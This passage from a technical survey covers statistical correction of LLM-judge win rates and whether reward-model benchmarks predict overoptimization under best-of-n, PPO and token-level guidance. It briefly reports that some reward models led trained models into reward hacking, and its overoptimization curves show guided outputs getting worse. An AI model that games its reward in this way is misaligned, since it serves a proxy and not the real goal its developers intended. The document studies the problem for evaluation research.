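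Averaging several judges reduces biases that differ between them but keeps any they share, just as averaging reward models does. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. A panel of the strongest available judges may therefore provide fewer independent judgments than its size suggests.

Plotting each judge's curve separately is more informative. If scores rise at high guidance strength for a judge related to the guide but fall for an unrelated judge, the first judge's relation to the guide is a likely cause of the difference. Agreement between the curves is weaker evidence, since both judges may favour long or well-formatted answers.

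The judges also need to be competent at the task. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, which uses questions with objectively correct answers. A panel chosen for its record on casual conversation could therefore judge mathematics poorly.

### Recovering the true win rate from human labels

Human labels can correct for biases that nobody has identified. People judge a sample of the comparisons, and the researcher uses their verdicts to estimate $s$ and $f$. Solving the equation for the measured win rate then gives

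$$w = \frac{p - f}{s - f}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and raise false alarms. With the right error rates, the correction recovers both true win rates in the example, $(0.56 - 0.2)/0.6 = 60\%$ and $(0.58 - 0.4)/0.4 = 45\%$.

The denominator, $s - f$, shows how well the judge separates better answers from worse ones. When it is small, small errors in the estimates become large errors in the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected win rate as

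$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{w^2 s(1-s)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-w)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of judge verdicts, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of human-labelled comparisons that the guided answer truly won and lost. More judge verdicts shrink only the first term. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) also points out, they cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from having few human labels.

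### Error rates at every guidance strength

The correction is valid only if $s$ and $f$ are the same in the labelled sample as in the comparisons being corrected. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that researchers usually keep the same judge and prompt. Keeping them the same isn't enough under guidance, because guidance changes the answers being judged. If the researcher in the example measured $f = 20\%$ at mild guidance and reused it at strong guidance, the corrected win rate would be $(0.58 - 0.2)/0.6$, or 63%, which is further from the true 45% than the uncorrected 58% is.

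The error rates must therefore be measured anew at each guidance strength. The closest experimental evidence comes from Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, who reused error rates across models instead of strengths. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimated differences were:

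| Method | Gemma's lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | – |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

Using the same judge error rates for Gemma and Qwen made a wrong conclusion look even more certain. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma ($s - f = 0.09$) than for Qwen ($s - f = 0.38$). Using separate rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

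It is sensible to check whether the judge's error rates differ between models, but finding no significant difference does not guarantee that a correction with shared rates will be accurate. On mathematics questions, the values of $s - f$ for the two models were statistically indistinguishable, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead of 8.9 points when the true accuracies were 0.3 points apart.

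Researchers sometimes reuse error rates because separate labels would cost too much. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a model's error rates at detecting similar points in pairs of reviews that included AI reviews, then applied those rates to pairs of human reviews, an assumption the paper calls plausible but untested. A partial solution is to let the error rates vary with visible features of the answers, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows. In the worked example, a researcher could correct the win rates for polished and plain answers separately and then combine them. Labels from one guidance strength could then be used at another, provided that polish was the only feature affecting the judge's errors.

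### How much labelling a judge can save

If people have to label comparisons at every guidance strength, their labels already give an estimate of the win rate without the judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when using those labels to correct a judge gives an estimate with lower variance. For a true win rate of 50% and unlimited judge verdicts, the judge must be right at least 85% of the time on both better and worse answers. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

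A combined estimate makes better use of the same labels. It starts from the win rate according to people and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's win rate on all comparisons and on the labelled ones:

$$\hat{w} = \bar{h} + \lambda\,(\bar{p}_{\text{all}} - \bar{p}_{\text{labelled}}).$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the win rate in the human-labelled sample. If the judge scored the guided answers unusually well in that sample, the sample was probably easy, and the formula lowers the estimate. The multiplier $\lambda$ is small when the judge's verdicts poorly predict people's, so a poor judge has little effect on the estimate.

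The table shows the three methods applied to the worked example, with people labelling 200 random comparisons at each strength and the judge giving unlimited verdicts. The margins are for 95% intervals.

| Method | Mild guidance | Strong guidance | Fall in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge corrected with measured error rates | 60% ± 9 | 45% ± 16 | 15 ± 18 |
| Human labels alone | 60% ± 7 | 45% ± 7 | 15 ± 10 |
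| Human labels and judge combined | 60% ± 5 | 45% ± 6 | 15 ± 8 |

Human labels alone can establish that quality fell, but the corrected judge can't. Adding the judge to 200 human labels is equivalent to having about 308 labels at mild guidance, but only about 239 at strong guidance, where the judge is more biased. With fewer labels, even a sizeable effect can't be detected. When *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two conditions separately with 48 human-labelled items each, the interval for their difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points.

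Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on how much human labelling a judge can save. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, no unbiased method can use the judge to make $n$ human labels give more precision than $n/(1-\rho^2)$ labels would give alone. When the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at the task, $\rho^2$ is at most one half, so the judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed. In tests on MMLU and MT-Bench, the limit stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the savings slightly.

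The theorem allows larger savings when judging an answer is much easier than writing it. It also assumes that people label a random sample. A researcher who cannot collect those labels at every guidance strength could still collect them at the strength the judge scores highest and at one milder setting. In the worked example, 200 labels at each would be enough to show that the milder setting is better.

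## Whether reward-model benchmarks predict failure

The least compute-intensive way to check a guide is to test it on a reward-model benchmark before using it. Such a benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with stored answers, labelled as better or worse. The reward model scores the answers, and its accuracy is the share of prompts on which the better answer gets the higher score. RewardBench, an early and widely used benchmark, has about 3,000 prompts with two answers each, so a test takes about 6,000 scores. Tracing a best-of-n curve up to $n = 1{,}024$ on 500 mathematics problems takes more than 500,000 scores. The smaller test is useful only if accuracy on stored answers predicts what happens under guidance.

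### What pairwise accuracy leaves out

Suppose the true quality of a base model's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Reward model A ranks the best 95% of the answers correctly but puts the worst 5% above them. Reward model B ranks the better half correctly and puts the worse half below it in random order.

Given two random answers, A is wrong when exactly one of them is from the misplaced 5%, which happens 9.5% of the time. B is wrong on half of the pairs in which both answers are from the worse half, or 12.5% of all pairs. A therefore has the higher accuracy, 90.5% against 87.5%. Under best-of-n, the average true quality of the chosen answer is:

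| $n$ | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

For A, the average is $n/(n+1) + 0.95^n - 0.95$. It peaks at $n = 4$, and by $n = 16$ guidance does worse than no guidance, because 56% of samples of 16 answers contain at least one misplaced answer. B's mistakes are harmless at large $n$ because answers from its lower half are almost never selected. Pairwise accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally.

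The difference between A and B shows when they compare more answers at once. Given ten random answers, A picks the best one 60% of the time, and B picks it 99.9% of the time.

For questions with right and wrong answers, pairwise accuracy does determine the result of best-of-2. Let $a$ be the base model's accuracy on a question and $c$ the probability that the reward model scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. Best-of-2 returns a right answer if both draws are right, or if one is right and the reward model prefers it, so its accuracy is

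$$a^2 + 2a(1-a)c = a + a(1-a)(2c-1).$$

With larger samples, best-of-n accuracy depends on more than $c$. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *ROC-N-Reroll* that accuracy on a question depends on the shape of the reward model's ROC curve. This curve plots the share of right answers scoring above each possible cut-off against the share of wrong answers scoring above it. The area under it is $c$, but at large $n$ only the end with the highest cut-offs matters. They also proved that results with few samples cannot, in general, predict results with many.

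### Accuracy and best-of-n

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence in favour of benchmarks. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. Most prompts have one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing scores 25%. An 8-billion-parameter Tulu model also generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven other tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest (best-of-16). Across the reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the average best-of-16 result on those tests.

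The 113 reward models' scores varied widely, and it is easier to predict that a poor reward model will do worse than a good one than to rank two good ones. The experiment also stops at $n = 16$. A high correlation in that range shows that accurate reward models select better answers under mild guidance, but it doesn't show how strong the guidance can get before the answers start to get worse.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a weaker link in a synthetic experiment. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reversing a different share of the training labels for each. Each model then served as the gold model for the other nine, which were treated as proxies, giving 90 pairs. For each pair, they divided the gain in gold reward from optimizing the proxy by the gain from optimizing the gold model itself. The rank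 correlation between this ratio and accuracy on RewardBench was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Proxies with similar accuracy could still have quite different results.

Accuracy would be enough if the proxy were the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. Wen and colleagues calculate the relation numerically, but it also has a simple form. With pairwise accuracy $c$, the gold reward rises

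$$\sin^2\big(\pi(c - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

times as fast as the proxy reward. At 75% accuracy it rises half as fast, and at 90% accuracy about nine-tenths as fast, and it never falls. The experiment did not always follow this rule. With the reward model trained on unaltered labels as gold, the gold reward hardly dropped as $n$ grew. With one trained on 15% reversed labels as gold, it declined for nearly every proxy, including proxies whose accuracy was similar to that in the first case.

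Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built a benchmark that shows such declines directly. They took prompts from five tests with checkable answers, collected 32 answers to each prompt from one of four language models, and kept mostly prompts on which between 10% and 90% of the answers were right. They used these answers to draw best-of-n curves up to $n = 32$. Many of the reward models overoptimized on MBPP Plus, a set of programming problems with unit tests.

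Some reward models on that test were poor even at comparing two answers. InternLM2-7B-Reward scored the correct program higher only 44% of the time, although its accuracy on mathematics problems was 73%. By the best-of-2 formula, a reward model with $c = 0.44$ lowers accuracy from 50% to 47% on a problem that the base model solves half the time. Pairwise accuracy can therefore predict a decline that starts at two samples, if the test covers the task the reward model will be used for.

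Wen and colleagues' results also show that accuracy predicts best-of-n results better when the benchmark prompts match the task. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on mathematics, while accuracy on chat, code or safety prompts had correlations between 0.24 and 0.34. Prediction may be even harder for personal taste. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compared three benchmarks for reward models that adapt to individual users, and the best of them had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-n results.

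### Measuring the gap between two curves

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, tried to predict the whole curve instead of a single result. They fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to the gold rewards, giving a curve $f$, and to the proxy rewards, giving a curve $g$. Their "degree of overoptimization" is the area between the curves as a share of the area under the gold curve:

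$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x) - g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx},$$

where $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $k$ the end of the sweep. They measured $\gamma$ for 14 public reward models on MATH-500, with up to 1,024 answers per problem and correctness as one of two gold signals. They then checked how well 16 benchmark designs predicted it. The table gives the share of the variation in $\gamma$ that some of these designs explained, with a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model as the base model.

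| Right answers | Wrong answers | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from a GPT-4 model without preference training | 3% |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from the same GPT-4 model | 18% |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 82% |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from various models | 94% |
| Three from various models | Three from various models | 94% |

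RewardBench's mathematics section uses the first design, which explains so little because a reward model can pass without checking the mathematics. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so length and style often reveal which solution is right. *AceMath* (2024) notes that accuracy on this section had passed 95%, while most reward models scored around 30% or lower on RewardMATH. RewardMATH pairs one right solution, rewritten by GPT-4, with nine wrong ones from language models.

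A high $\gamma$ doesn't necessarily mean the gold reward falls. If the gold reward rises steadily at half the rate of the proxy reward, $\gamma$ equals 1 even though there is no turning point.

Kim and colleagues warn against treating $\gamma$ as the target. Designs that predicted $\gamma$ better usually predicted PPO results better, but only up to a point. One design explained about 90% of the variation in $\gamma$ but 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained over 83% of the variation in PPO results. Some of that difference may be chance, since there were only 14 reward models.

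### Why training is harder to predict

Benchmark scores predict results less well for reinforcement learning, because it depends on more than how the reward model ranks responses. In Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments with 17 reward models, low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models that scored from about 50 to 68 all did similarly well. Results dropped sharply, even for some of the reward models with the highest benchmark scores, when the reward model was built on a different model from the one being trained or had learned from different prompts.

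Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give one explanation. Reinforcement learning by policy gradient, the family of methods that includes PPO, raises the probability of answers that score above the model's average. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to every likely answer, the model learns little, even if the reward model ranks the answers perfectly. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average variance of the rewards across the model's own answers to a prompt. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer.

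To test this, they took a gold reward model and shrank the differences between its scores without changing their order. The resulting reward model had 100% accuracy, but over the same number of training rounds it raised the gold reward of a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model less than reward models with accuracies of about 60% to 75% did. After one pass through the data, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the Pythia model's own answers.

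Best-of-n avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. Token scoring is partly affected. Compressed scores, which accuracy does not detect, weaken the steering, but raising the weight corrects this if the compression is uniform. If the scores are compressed on only some prompts, a single weight will steer too little on those prompts and too much on the rest.

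Frick and colleagues tested their benchmark against human opinion. They used each of nine reward models to label training data for a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained the copies with DPO, and had visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes between the resulting models. Accuracy on human preference pairs predicted the votes best, and the benchmark reached a correlation of 0.77 with them. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes. Both findings are uncertain. With nine models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers picked the best of many measures. They also chose reward models that did well on RewardBench, which limits how well its scores can distinguish them.

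*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version of accuracy meant to count only the mistakes that matter in training. It ignores a wrong ranking if the worse answer scores below the average of the model's own answers, because training will not make that answer more likely. Across 13 reward models and four language models, this measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and were sometimes negative. The same idea suits best-of-n if the threshold is much higher, because at $n = 64$ the winner almost always comes from the top tenth of the proxy's ranking.

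### Whose answers to test on

The evidence for testing a reward model on answers from the base model it will guide is mixed. Razin and colleagues compared a reward model trained only on the Pythia model's own answers with one trained only on answers from the public UltraFeedback dataset.

| Training answers | Accuracy on the model's own answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 66.0% | 63.0% |
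| UltraFeedback | 58.7% | 76.2% |

A benchmark built from UltraFeedback would clearly score the second higher, but reward models of that type worked poorly for training other models and tended to cause reward hacking. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for image captions. Retraining a reward model on checked outputs of the captioning model improved the reward model's best-of-n choices but lowered its benchmark accuracy.

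Wen and colleagues found no such advantage. When they replaced RewardBench's answers with answers from the model being optimized, the rank correlation with best-of-n results fell from 0.75 to 0.64, and the correlation with PPO results rose only from 0.61 to 0.65. The two studies may disagree because their reward models were trained differently. Wen and colleagues' models differed only in how many training labels were reversed, which probably harms judgement of all answers in much the same way. Razin and colleagues' models were trained on different kinds of answers, so each was better at judging text like its training data. Public reward models also differ in their training answers, so it is safer to test them on the base model's own answers.

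Using five answers per prompt instead of two also helped in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but it raised the correlation for best-of-n only from 0.64 to 0.66. The gains in Kim and colleagues' study were much larger, perhaps because the extra answers came from many models and included more of the mistakes on which their reward models differed.

### Unfinished answers

All these results concern finished answers, but token scoring applies the reward model to fragments. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) proves that a reward model trained only on complete answers may give fragments arbitrary scores. Training doesn't constrain those scores because its formula contains only the scores of complete answers. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports that the scores of standard reward models are largely incoherent until near the end of an answer.

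Two measurements are more encouraging. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports that, on 50 prompts, the correlation between the scores of partial and finished answers rose from 0.51 after the first block of text to 0.97 after the third. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.81 between the scores of the first 100 tokens and of the whole answer. That figure is somewhat inflated because some answers were shorter than 100 tokens, so both scores covered the same text. If these correlations pool different prompts, they also partly reflect differences in score between prompts, which don't help in choosing between two continuations of the same prompt. Both studies also use the reward model's own final score as the reference, so the correlations can't reveal errors in that score.

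Researchers also disagree about the right score for a fragment. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* uses the average reward of the possible continuations, while *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) uses the reward of the best one. Suppose one opening leads to a reward of 10 a tenth of the time and otherwise 0, and another always leads to 3. Scoring by the best continuation favors the first opening, even though its average reward is only 1. Under guidance, the relevant reward is that of the answer the guided model would go on to write, and that answer changes with the guidance strength.

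This makes a fixed test set less suitable for token-level guidance than for best-of-n. One stored set of answers can be used to compute a whole best-of-n curve, but in token-level guidance each choice of token changes the text that the reward model scores next. A test set of fragments from the unguided base model would not include the unusual text that strong guidance produces, where failure is most likely.

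Logit arithmetic has no separate reward model to test, but the small models' implicit reward can rank stored answers. None of the benchmark studies above checked whether ranking accuracy predicts the best multiplier $\alpha$, or whether accuracy on fragments predicts the best weight in token scoring.

A direct test would be to take pairs of fragments from the guided model, complete each fragment many times under the same guidance, and grade the completions with a gold signal. With 1,000 pairs and 20 completions per fragment, this requires 40,000 completions at each guidance strength. Measuring the gold reward itself at that strength requires only one answer to each of 1,000 prompts.
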